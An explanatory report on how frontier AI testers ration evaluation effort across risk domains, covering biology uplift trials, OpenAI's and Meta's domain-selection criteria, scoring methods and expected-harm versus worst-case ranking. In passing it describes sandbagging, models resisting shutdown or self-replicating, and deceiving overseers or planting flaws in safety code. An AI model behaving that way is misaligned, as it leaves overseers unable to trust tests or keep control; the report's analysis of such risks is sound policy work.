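# Criteria for prioritizing assessment effort across AI risk domains

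## Who tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and what has to be rationed

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The companies that build them test them for abilities that could contribute to serious harm, as do government institutes and independent organisations. These abilities include helping someone make a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks, speeding up AI research, and acting for long stretches without human direction. An assessment, or evaluation, is any structured test or study of what a system can do or tends to do. A risk domain is a class of harm that testers treat as a unit, such as biological weapons or cyberattack.

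Nobody tests every conceivable domain thoroughly. The best tests take months and need people who are hard to find, and developers release new models faster than that. Testers therefore choose which dangers to study in laboratory trials, which to check with quiz questions, and which to leave untested. Such choices are routine in risk management, the general discipline of finding, judging and reducing risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) divides risk management into planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation, and lists ranking risks to allocate resources among its traditional uses. It also argues that emerging safety practice for frontier AI often fits badly with the established standards.

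### One domain, from quiz to laboratory

Biology is the easiest domain in which to see what an assessment consists of, because testers have tried almost every method on it.

The testing method that takes the least labour is a set of questions with known answers. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, developed two such sets with the Center for AI Safety, and Meta used both on one of its own models, as its *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) describes. The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical troubleshooting of virology experiments. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers practical knowledge about pathogens that biosecurity experts consider high-priority. Software gives the model the questions, marks its answers and compares its score with human experts' scores. Once the questions exist, testing each new model takes little extra labour.

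The scores are harder to interpret than they look. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone could download, reports results from two tests. On 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, every model tested scored above the human average of 40%. The second test had 108 questions, each of which presented a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, described the failed result and asked for a fix. On this test, every model scored below both the 42% median of 19 PhD scientists with laboratory experience and the 54% the scientists reached by consensus. Each taken alone, the two results would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the models had overtaken people at laboratory advice.

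Expert red-teaming is the next step up from a fixed list of questions. Specialists question the model freely, press on weak answers and judge whether the model's help would matter to someone working in a lab. This catches things the question-writers did not think of, but it takes experts' time, and the results depend on which experts take part.

Uplift studies measure what people achieve with the model's help, which neither of the other methods does. They compare people who have the model with people who have only the tools otherwise available. Some of these studies are done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested ten people without a science background on written and multiple-choice problems over two months, and 47 people with science training and some programming on longer coding tasks, typically one each.

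The most realistic tests take place in a real laboratory. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use the ordinary internet, and the other could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. Full attendance would have come to almost 24,000 hours of laboratory time.

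Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. With only nine successes, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial cannot rule out that the models more than doubled the chance of success or cut it to a quarter. Other measures suggested that the models helped somewhat. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the language-model group succeeded against 55.3% of the other group, just short of conventional significance. A post hoc pooled analysis estimated a gain of about 1.4 times on a typical task, though its interval also included no effect. Overall, the models seem to have given a modest benefit, and possibly none.

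The trial also tested models that were at least half a year old when its results were published, since it ended in August 2025 and the paper reporting it appeared the following February. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) and colleagues from SecureBio and the research organisation RAND reviewed the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice and that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes. Some of the difficulty that seemed to come from participants' lack of hands-on skill may therefore have come from bad advice. They expect that studies with newer models could find more uplift, but this has not yet been shown in the laboratory.

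### Screens and in-depth studies

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates tests that take little effort from those that take a lot. The first kind, "Scalable Evaluations", are automated tests of some proxy for the dangerous ability, each with a preset score that indicates a model may have reached a level of concern. The second kind, "Deep Dives", include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. Every model the policy covers goes through the automated tests before release. A Deep Dive happens when the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, wants more evidence.

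This kind of screening makes sense when the screen rarely misses. OpenAI says it wants its tests to have high precision (most alarms are real) and high recall (most real cases raise an alarm). Recall matters more for rationing, because if no score crosses its threshold, the group may conclude that the model lacks the ability and recommend nothing further. If the screen has missed a real case, the expensive study that might have caught the error then never takes place. There can also be no alarm in a domain for which nobody has built a screen.

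The laboratory trial suggests that question sets overstate how much practical help a model gives, since models that did very well on biology questions gave novices little help in the lab. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of research priorities, seems to make the opposite judgement, that most AI risk evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risks. Both can be true, because the trial measured what typical novices got out of the models, whereas a worst case involves the most skilled or persistent user, with better tools than the tester had. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation, the effort to draw out a system's full ability, as a lower bound on what people may later get the model to do.

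### How a result leads to a decision

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does when a test result reaches a certain level. There are several such frameworks, and OpenAI's has the procedure that is easiest to follow from start to finish. The framework covers only "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

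For each domain, the developer first writes a threat model, an account of who or what causes the harm, by which steps, and where the AI system contributes. One of OpenAI's threat models in the biological domain concerns a "novice", someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon but lacks the knowledge. The developer then sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which its framework requires more protection. OpenAI sets two in this domain. A model reaches "High" if it gives that novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 could give. It reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process through connected equipment without human intervention.

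The threshold concerns what a model can do in the real world, and the test score is only evidence of that. Staff report the scores and any doubts about them to the Safety Advisory Group, which may decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it has not, or ask for a Deep Dive. If the model has crossed it, OpenAI must have safeguards in place: refusals that hold up against attempts to get round them, monitoring of use, or access restricted to trusted customers. At the High threshold, these must be ready before release, and at Critical they must also cover development. The group then judges whether the safeguards are enough and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject.

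In 2026 OpenAI applied its upper level, Critical, for the first time. It had already warned that its model Astra might reach that level in cybersecurity, and after further tests it concluded in *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, that the model had. OpenAI found that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It strengthened its safeguards and went ahead with the release. Two months later, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, it released a specialised model with the same rating to a small group of vetted security customers. Test results can therefore determine who gets a model and on what terms, as well as whether it is released at all.

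Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI was revising the framework. No replacement for the April 2025 version seems to have appeared by late November.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

Everything so far concerns capability, which is what a system can do when someone tries hard to make it. Propensity is what it tends to do unprompted or under ordinary instructions. One model might be able to write working attack code but never do so unless asked, while a less capable model might take small unauthorised steps whenever they help it finish a task. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a successful demonstration of an ability reveals little by itself about when a system will attempt the task or how reliably it will succeed.

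Capability and propensity need different tests. To measure capability, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software. To measure propensity, a tester has to leave the model's inclinations unchanged and watch it in situations like those it will meet in use, and there is no end to such situations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that some problems may appear only in real-world use.

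Whether a model's abilities or its tendencies matter more depends on the threat model. In misuse, a person supplies the intent, so the main unknown about the model is its ability. In loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down an AI system, the system's own tendencies are part of the danger, and they can also distort capability tests. OpenAI studies "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently under evaluation than in real conditions. OpenAI proposes finding a way of testing that overcomes the effect or, failing that, assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model can do.

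### The testers and their shortages

Developers do most of the testing that bears directly on a release, since they have the model first and decide whether to release it. Among governments, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute is the best-funded agency that regularly evaluates leading models, according to Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*. It received a further £120 million in October 2026, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The third group is outside evaluators, such as SecureBio and Active Site, the organisation that ran the laboratory trial. Developers often decide what part these evaluators play in a release. OpenAI, for example, commits to bringing in third parties if it judges that a model warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

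They compete for the same few things:

- Specialist staff. Someone has to write the virology questions, sit the baseline exam and judge the answers, and few people can.
- Time before release. OpenAI gave its faster pace of deployment as the reason for relying on automated tests, with periodic deeper studies to check them. An eight-week trial does not fit into a release schedule of a few weeks, even before recruitment and analysis.
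- Compute, the processing power that the same company needs to train and run its models. Testing at the highest settings uses it, and so do the safeguards that follow; Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.
- Access to the model. An outside tester who gets only the public version, with its refusals intact, may end up measuring the refusals. Only the developer can supply anything else, or permit the additional training that a determined misuser of a downloadable model would try.
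- Classified knowledge. OpenAI holds that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, so a company can have money, staff and time and still be unable to run the test that matters.

### Scope, depth and order

When people say that a developer "prioritises" biological risk, they may mean that it tests for that risk at all (scope), that it puts more effort into it than into other domains (depth), or that it tests for it first (order). A good reason for one of these decisions can be a bad reason for another.

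OpenAI's framework shows that whether a domain is in scope does not settle how much effort it receives. Chemical weapons are in scope but receive little evaluation of their own, because the company concentrates on biology, which it considers potentially more severe, and takes the biological results as indicators for both. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 because it did not meet the company's definition of severe harm, but it still investigates political influence operations that use its products, so a domain can be out of scope in one document and receive effort under another. Nuclear risk is an intermediate case, on a second list of domains that OpenAI researches without committing to measure every model.

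Order gets less attention than scope or budget, and it can undo decisions about both. Suppose that a team has six weeks before a release to run in-depth studies of two domains, both in scope and with equal budgets. Each study takes four weeks and needs the same specialists. The second study will finish two weeks after the release, so the people deciding whether to release will have only the screening results for that domain. OpenAI runs its full automated suite on every covered model, so among its main domains, order matters only when the Safety Advisory Group chooses which Deep Dives to request. OpenAI's published policy has no rule for that choice beyond the group's need for evidence.

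Developers explain their choice of domains in varying detail. OpenAI has published five criteria that a domain must meet to get onto its main list, while others have published less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Google DeepMind's framework 10% for how it prioritises severe and probable risks. Google DeepMind states that it chose domains where severe risks seem most likely to arise, but it neither sets out the scenarios it considered nor justifies why the chosen ones are the most severe or probable. The score measures what the company disclosed, and the company may have done the analysis privately, where outsiders cannot check it.

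*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists as unresolved how far anyone can rely on capability assessments for decisions about risk. If the tests are weak evidence, allocating them carefully is worth less. It remains to establish what reasons testers give for putting one danger ahead of another, and whether those reasons hold in hard cases.

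## The selection criteria that developers and regulators have published

OpenAI and Meta have each published a short list of conditions that a risk must meet before the company commits to testing its leading models for it. The lists overlap heavily, and OpenAI credits Meta's as an influence on its own. Neither list includes a rule for dividing effort among the domains that qualify.

### OpenAI's five criteria

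OpenAI calls the domains it commits to measuring "Tracked Categories". It has three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a system's ability to speed up AI research, including research that improves the system itself. In its framework of April 2025, OpenAI tracks a capability if it creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

- **Plausible.** Someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI enables a severe harm in that area.
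- **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm".
- **Severe.** At least one plausible threat model in the area ends in severe harm, as OpenAI defines it.
- **Net new.** Nobody can currently bring about the outcome with existing tools and without frontier AI, at that scale, with that kind of threat actor or for that cost. OpenAI gives the tools of 2021 as an example of the baseline.
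- **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the severe harm as soon as the outcome occurs, or the harm becomes inevitable because no feasible measure could remedy it.

The words about scale, actor and cost make "net new" much broader. States have already built biological weapons, but one built by a novice would still count as new. "Plausible" sets no minimum probability. "Severe" requires only one threat model with severe harm, so a capability can qualify even if nearly everyone uses it harmlessly. A risk meets the last criterion if its harm is either immediate or impossible to undo.

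Two of OpenAI's five criteria, "plausible" and "severe", are nearly the same test. A risk is plausible if there is a pathway to severe harm, and severe if there is a plausible threat model that ends in severe harm. It is hard to think of a domain that would pass one and fail the other, so the list has closer to four independent conditions than five.

OpenAI's documents support two readings of "measurable". The framework requires only that OpenAI can construct suitable tests. The accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), describes Tracked Categories as established areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards". A domain for which good tests are feasible but not yet built would meet the framework's wording but not the announcement's.

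OpenAI applies the criteria through what it calls a holistic risk assessment, which draws on its own research, outside experts, industry bodies, the US government and legal mandates. The criteria therefore require judgement, and people could disagree about whether a domain meets them. OpenAI's published reasoning follows the list most closely for AI self-improvement. The company argues that a rapid, hard-to-track acceleration in AI capabilities poses a plausible, net new and potentially irremediable risk of severe harm, and that it can measure models' capacity for self-improvement with its own tests.

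### Research Categories

A capability that misses the criteria can still go on a second list. OpenAI defines Research Categories as capabilities that do not meet the five tests but could cause or contribute to severe harm, and on which it is working now to prepare. There are five:

- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions without human direction;
- sandbagging, which the previous section described;
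- autonomous replication and adaptation, the ability to survive, copy itself, gather resources and resist shutdown;
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving overseers or planting flaws in safety code;
- nuclear and radiological threats.

For each of them, OpenAI promises to develop threat models, improve the science of measurement, and share summaries of its findings where feasible. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and can recommend changes to the framework.

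The list includes capabilities that need more research before anyone can measure them rigorously, and others that may do no direct harm but could weaken the protections against the tracked dangers, as sandbagging would by making the tests unreliable. The second kind can affect a release even though it is off the main list. If a model reaches High or Critical in any Tracked Category, OpenAI plans to respond to long-range autonomy by requiring a report on the safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that causes harm on its own initiative.

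OpenAI's second list matters because the five criteria mix properties of the harm (severity, newness and speed) with measurability and, to some extent, plausibility, which depend on how much research people have done. A domain that fails because the harm is small deserves little attention, but one that fails because nobody yet knows how to test for it may deserve more research than the domains that pass. The second list allows for this, although it doesn't commit OpenAI to any amount of research on each domain.

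### Meta's four criteria, before and after

Meta's framework (2025), published two months before OpenAI's, requires a risk to be plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Three of these four criteria reappear in OpenAI's list almost word for word. The main difference is that Meta has no separate measurability criterion. Its "plausible" criterion includes a similar test, requiring a causal pathway along which testers can define and simulate at least one threat scenario.

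Meta calls its method "outcomes-led". Its staff start with the catastrophic outcomes they want to prevent, identify the threat scenarios that could lead to each one and the abilities a model would need in each scenario, and test for those abilities. In 2025 Meta argued that this "enables prioritization" because the company could concentrate on the most urgent outcomes, which it considered to be cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, rather than on many theoretical risks.

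Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (second version, April 2026) keeps both the outcomes-led method and the four criteria, but changes three other things. The two therefore work together, with the method generating candidates and the criteria being used to select among them.

Meta's 2026 text defines "net new" more tightly. The 2025 version compared the outcome with what people could do using existing tools and resources. Read literally, those include AI models already on the market, so a harm that earlier models had made possible would no longer count as new. The 2026 version closes this gap by adding "without access to general-purpose AI". OpenAI had excluded frontier AI from its baseline a year earlier, so Meta may in turn have borrowed from OpenAI.

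Meta also lowered its standard for requiring extra protection. In 2025 the critical threshold covered models that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. In 2026 the main standard for both upper thresholds is whether a model could "substantially contribute" to one, which Meta defines as being a material factor in the outcome. This widens what testers have to look for in each domain but does not change the choice of domains.

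The largest change is the addition of loss of control as a third domain, which fits the criteria awkwardly. For the other two domains, Meta names harms, such as mass casualties from a cyberattack. For loss of control, it names two failures of the means of control, neither of which kills anyone by itself: losing the ability to evaluate a system's safety before deployment and losing the ability to monitor it in operation. Meta explains that it cannot foresee many of the eventual harms or when they would occur, and that it assumes catastrophic harm would eventually follow once a system stopped performing as intended. The domain therefore meets the "catastrophic" criterion by assumption. The assumption may well be right, but it means that Meta did not select the domain by applying the criterion.

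Meta, like OpenAI, has a category for risks that narrowly miss its criteria. It labels several outcomes "emerging" because it considers the existing tests for them too immature: nuclear and radiological harm, physical autonomy (for example, swarms of drones that injure people without human supervision), and other ways of losing control of AI, including a gradual erosion of people's ability to oversee it. Meta also concedes that some catastrophic harms will fail the criteria because they unfold gradually or because people can partly remedy them. It considers these harms serious and handles them through other safety processes.

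### The industry's common features

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) surveys the frameworks of the Forum's members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum identifies four features of the risks for which such frameworks are especially valuable: heightened marginal risk (more danger than existing tools already create), severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. It suggests using these features to judge whether a newly identified risk should enter a framework, but does not require a risk to have all four.

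| Criterion | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, February 2025 | Meta, April 2026 | Frontier Model Forum, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway to harm | Identifiable causal pathway, enabled by frontier AI | Identifiable causal pathway with at least one scenario that testers can simulate | As in 2025 | Credible pathway, which may be unlikely |
| Measurability | Feasible tests that closely track the potential for harm | No separate criterion | No separate criterion | Not among the features |
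| Severity | One plausible threat model with thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects | As in 2025 | Severe harm to many people, or losses in the tens of billions of dollars |
| Newness | Impossible at that scale, for that actor or at that cost without frontier AI | Impossible at that scale, for that actor or at that cost with existing tools | As in 2025, with general-purpose AI excluded from the existing tools | More risk than a similarly effective existing tool would create |
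| Speed or permanence | Felt at once, or inevitable for lack of a remedy | Felt at once, or inevitable for lack of a remedy | As in 2025 | Instantaneous or potentially irreversible |
| How the items combine | All five required | All four required | All four required | Features the risks share |

The rows are similar, but their differences can decide whether a domain qualifies. The Forum reports emerging agreement on including advanced autonomous behaviour, but also says that these risks lack established assessment frameworks. Such a domain can meet criteria that do not mention measurement. Under OpenAI's criteria, only the part concerned with self-improvement qualified, and most of the rest became Research Categories.

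### Companies and governments without such a list

Anthropic and Google DeepMind give their reasons in more general terms. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* focuses on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and leaves other regulatory obligations to separate documents. Anthropic (2026) also holds that the governance of these risks should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable". Neither phrase is specific enough to determine whether a new danger belongs in the policy. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It lists the domains in Anthropic's policy as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research; and cyber operations.

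Google DeepMind explains how it sets thresholds better than how it chooses domains. The company, as quoted by METR, analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then sets each threshold at the minimal set of abilities a model would need to follow one. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers severe risks from the high-impact capabilities of frontier models. The company's reason for choosing its domains is still the one reported in the previous section, that severe risks seem most likely to arise there. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, reports that the latest version merged the domains of misalignment and machine-learning research. The review judges the update an improvement but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgement. Google DeepMind (2025) also says it intends to address risks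 "in proportion to their severity", a principle for grading effort that a pass-or-fail list cannot provide.

Some developers set a severity criterion of thousands of deaths, but others also cover harms that are not catastrophic. METR found that Nvidia's policy covers unlawful discrimination at scale and that Cohere's covers child sexual exploitation and insecure computer code.

Under Measure 4.1 of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which METR reproduces, a company that signs the code must define risk tiers for each systemic risk it has identified. The tiers must be measurable and based on model capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. A signatory must therefore find a way to measure every risk it identifies, whereas OpenAI makes measurability a condition for putting a risk on its main list. California's Senate Bill 53 requires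 large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

The United Kingdom uses a different sort of criterion in its general national risk planning, which is not specific to AI testing. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that lie more than two years ahead or that assessors consider less likely than once in 100,000 years. None of the developers' lists has a minimum probability or a time limit.

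### Criteria as gates

OpenAI's rule requires a domain's risks to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Each domain either passes or fails. Biology and cybersecurity both pass, and nothing in the five criteria implies that one should get more specialists or an earlier study than the other. The criteria also leave out cost and the amount of testing that other organisations already do, and any budget would need to account for both.

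OpenAI does rank some risks, but outside the list. It prioritizes biological tests over chemical ones and nuclear research over radiological research, in both cases because the potential severity is greater. The company had already used severity as a threshold to decide what was in scope, and here it uses the degree of severity to set priorities.

Results also depend on how people draw the boundaries of a domain. A domain needs only one severe threat model to pass the severity gate, so a broad domain passes more easily than a narrow one and can bring in lesser dangers along with the severe one. Splitting a domain can leave those lesser dangers out. In April 2025 OpenAI split its Model Autonomy category into self-improvement, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication and adaptation, and kept only self-improvement on its main list.

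Requiring a domain to pass every gate also turns small errors of judgement into frequent exclusions. Suppose assessors judge each of five gates correctly 90% of the time, independently of the others. A domain that truly meets all five passes with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the assessors wrongly exclude it about 41% of the time. A domain that truly fails exactly one gate gets in only about 7% of the time (0.1 × 0.9⁴). Real judgements are unlikely to be independent, and those of OpenAI's "plausible" and "severe" criteria certainly are not, so the true figures would differ, but the errors would still clearly lean towards exclusion. A company that wants to avoid expensive commitments to doubtful risks may accept this, but it makes the method poorly suited to finding neglected dangers.

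The gates' biggest drawback is how they treat domains that narrowly fail. In one invented example, AI trading agents set off a market crash. The pathway is clear, testers can simulate it, the speed and scale are new, and the damage is immediate. But nobody dies, and the best estimate of the loss is $90 billion, with a plausible range of $50 billion to $200 billion, so the domain just misses the severity gate. Fake restaurant reviews written by AI fail every gate, because they cause no severe harm that could have a clear pathway, be tracked by a test, or happen immediately.

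OpenAI's threshold of "hundreds of billions" of dollars means at least $100 billion, so on the best estimate the trading agents fail one criterion by $10 billion, well within the uncertainty. OpenAI's rule would then exclude both the trading agents and the fake reviews from the Tracked Categories. The trading agents might not qualify as a Research Category either, because a Research Category must have the potential to cause or contribute to the same severe harm. In that case, OpenAI would leave them to its other safety work, along with the fake reviews. The trading agents would easily qualify under the Forum's description, which sets its floor in the tens of billions.

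### Scores and weights

The usual alternative is to score each domain on each criterion, weight each score by the criterion's importance, and add the results. The table below shows this method for four invented domains, with scores from 0 to 10, equal weights, and a pass mark of 6 on every gate. The last column multiplies the scores instead of adding them.

| Invented domain | Plausible | Measurable | Severe | Net new | Fast or permanent | Gates | Sum | Product |
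|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading agents | 9 | 9 | 5 | 9 | 9 | Out | 41 | 32,805 |
| Just good enough on everything | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | In | 30 | 7,776 |
| Clear, new, instant and harmless | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Out | 40 | 0 |
| Weak on everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Out | 5 | 1 |

Adding the scores corrects the treatment of near misses, since the trading agents come first and the domain that barely passes each gate falls behind them. But adding also lets strength on one criterion make up for failure on another, so a completely harmless domain comes second. The best argument for gates is that no amount of measurability should make up for the absence of harm. Multiplying the scores avoids both mistakes here, since a zero on any criterion removes a domain and a near miss lowers its score only slightly. But marks out of ten are not quantities, and multiplying them makes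 sense only if they stand for something real, such as a probability or a number of deaths.

Standard practice in multi-criteria analysis, the formal comparison of options on several criteria, is to screen options first and then score them. Mengesha and colleagues apply this to the related problem of which capabilities a government should have ready for an AI crisis. For each pairing of a capability with a crisis scenario, raters answer three yes-or-no questions about whether the scenario creates a need for the capability, whether a competent government could deploy it in time without special preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate the capability's effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. The scales are deliberately coarse because, with few raters, a reliable ranking is more useful than a finer but noisier one.

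Mengesha and colleagues turn the ratings into priorities without weights, using decision rules that each combine several minimum conditions. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability is needed, is at least moderately effective and has no severe side effects. A stricter rule counts only the scenarios in which the capability changes the course of the crisis. These pass-or-fail conditions produce a ranking because the raters apply them to many scenarios and count the passes. OpenAI asks whether at least one threat model in a domain is severe, and does not count how many are.

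In their pilot, most of the rules ranked the capabilities in nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. Under the stricter rule, mobilising institutions fell to 4% of scenarios, while containing a deployed AI system rose to 32%. The team rated only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats these results as tentative.

The same counting would work for test domains, but Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge a problem with it in their own case. Without weights, a subject counts for more if the library has more scenarios about it. They give the example of American emergency planners, whose 15 national scenarios included 12 about terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities towards it. Meta's 2026 framework would have the same problem, since it sets out five threat scenarios for chemical and biological risks, four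 for loss of control and three for cybersecurity. Counting them would put cybersecurity last only because of how finely Meta's staff divided each subject.

Even a sound ranking of risk domains does not determine how much effort each should get. Mengesha and colleagues say that their gates produce a robust ordering but not an allocation of resources, and that trading off one class of threat against another takes further judgement. For example, a team with 100 weeks of specialist time that knows biology outranks cybersecurity could split the weeks 90 to 10 or 55 to 45, and both would be consistent with the ranking. To choose between those splits, the team would need to estimate how much the next week of testing would achieve in each domain.

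## Ranking by expected harm or by the worst case

To divide a testing budget, a team needs some idea of how harmful each risk domain is. It can rank domains by the harm they would do on average or by the most harm they could do. Most published frameworks instead use a cruder rule that is much easier to apply.

### Three rules

The expected harm of a domain is the sum of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. If the possible harms have sizes h₁, h₂ and so on, with yearly probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then:

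expected harm = p₁h₁ + p₂h₂ + …

Worst-case severity is the largest harm that assessors consider plausible, or max(h₁, h₂, …). Probability matters only in deciding which harms are plausible enough to include. After that, a harm with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as an equally severe one that will probably happen next year.

Frameworks mostly use a severity floor, under which a domain qualifies if at least one plausible pathway leads to a harm above some fixed size. OpenAI's "plausible" and "severe" criteria together make up such a rule. It doesn't require estimating probabilities, but it also doesn't rank the domains that pass.

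OpenAI estimates the likelihood of severe harm later, after testing, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) observed that companies across the industry also asked mainly whether a model's abilities could cause large-scale harm, and paid less attention to how likely that was. They considered this a mistake, because it can make capability thresholds too strict when something else, such as society's defences, would prevent the harm.

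Their criticism applies less strongly to decisions about what to test. A capability threshold that is too strict keeps a useful model from people, whereas an unnecessary test only takes time and staff away from other tests. It therefore seems reasonable to run a quick screen when harm is merely possible, but to require a rough estimate of its probability before spending months on a laboratory trial.

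### A ranking that depends on an unknown number

In a hypothetical example, domain A has a 10% chance each year of an event that kills 200 people, and domain B has a 0.01% chance each year of an event that kills a million.

| | Yearly chance | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths a year | Passes a floor of 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain A | 10% | 200 | 20 | No |
| Domain B, lowest estimate | 0.001% | 1,000,000 | 10 | Yes |
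| Domain B, central estimate | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 | Yes |
| Domain B, highest estimate | 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | Yes |

At the central estimate, all three rules favour B. But if assessors know only that B's annual probability lies between 0.001% and 0.1%, its expected deaths could be from half of A's to fifty times A's. Expected harm ranks A above B if that probability is below 0.002%, or one chance in 50,000 a year. The worst-case ranking and the severity floor favour B across the whole range.

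Waiting for evidence doesn't help much with B. A has about a 96% chance of happening at least once in 30 years, so the historical record would soon show roughly how common it is. B has a 97% chance of not happening in that time even at the highest estimate, and almost certainly wouldn't happen at the lowest, so 30 years without B would be nearly useless for telling the two estimates apart.

One option is to average over the range. If every probability between 0.001% and 0.1% is equally likely, B's expected deaths are 505 a year. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, they are about 215. Both averages rank B above A, but by a factor of 25 in one case and 11 in the other, and both are reasonable ways to represent the same ignorance. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, similarly considers it essentially arbitrary to treat unknown probabilities as equal,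 because by assumption there is no reason to think that they are equal.

Sunstein calls cases like B "bounded uncertainty", in which analysts know only a range for the probability. He suggests breakeven analysis for them, which means checking whether the decision would be the same everywhere in the range. In his example, a regulation costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worthwhile whatever the probabilities. B fails this check because its range contains the probability at which the decision changes. The exercise still makes the problem easier, because assessors who could never agree on B's probability might agree on whether it is more or less than one in 50,000.

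### The argument for ranking by the worst case

The argument for ranking by the worst case starts from how quickly the probability of an event falls as its size increases. In some fields, it falls so quickly that the largest events hardly affect the average, while in others it falls slowly. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a distribution "fat-tailed" if the probability of extreme events approaches zero more slowly than exponentially.

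If a danger has a 1% yearly chance of killing at least 1,000 people, and the chance falls tenfold each time the death toll grows tenfold, then events that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people contribute about 23 expected deaths a year. Each later tenfold range contributes the same amount, so an analyst who ignores events above a million deaths leaves out half of the expected harm from events that kill between 1,000 and a billion people. If the chance instead falls a hundredfold at each step, the tail is still fat by Weitzman's definition, but each range contributes only a tenth as much as the one before, and ignoring the largest events leaves out very little expected harm. A fat tail therefore makes the worst case decisive only if the chance falls slowly enough as the death toll grows.

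Weitzman reaches a stronger conclusion by adding ignorance and risk aversion. People cannot learn the frequency of very rare disasters from a limited record, so even a careful analyst's estimates keep a fat tail. He combines this with the standard assumption that a loss hurts more when people have less left. In his model, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption then becomes infinite unless the analyst limits how bad a catastrophe can be. This result, his "dismal theorem", means in practice that the answer depends on a limit that no data can supply. Nordhaus, another economist of climate change, stresses that the theorem holds only with fat tails and strong risk aversion.

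Another premise is that some losses are unrecoverable. Averages are a good guide for a gambler who will play thousands of rounds, since good and bad rounds even out, but a poor one when a single loss ends the game. The philosopher John Rawls, whom Sunstein discusses, gave three conditions under which it makes sense to focus on the worst case: the chooser can't assign reliable probabilities, cares little about gains beyond a secure minimum, and faces outcomes that "one can hardly accept".

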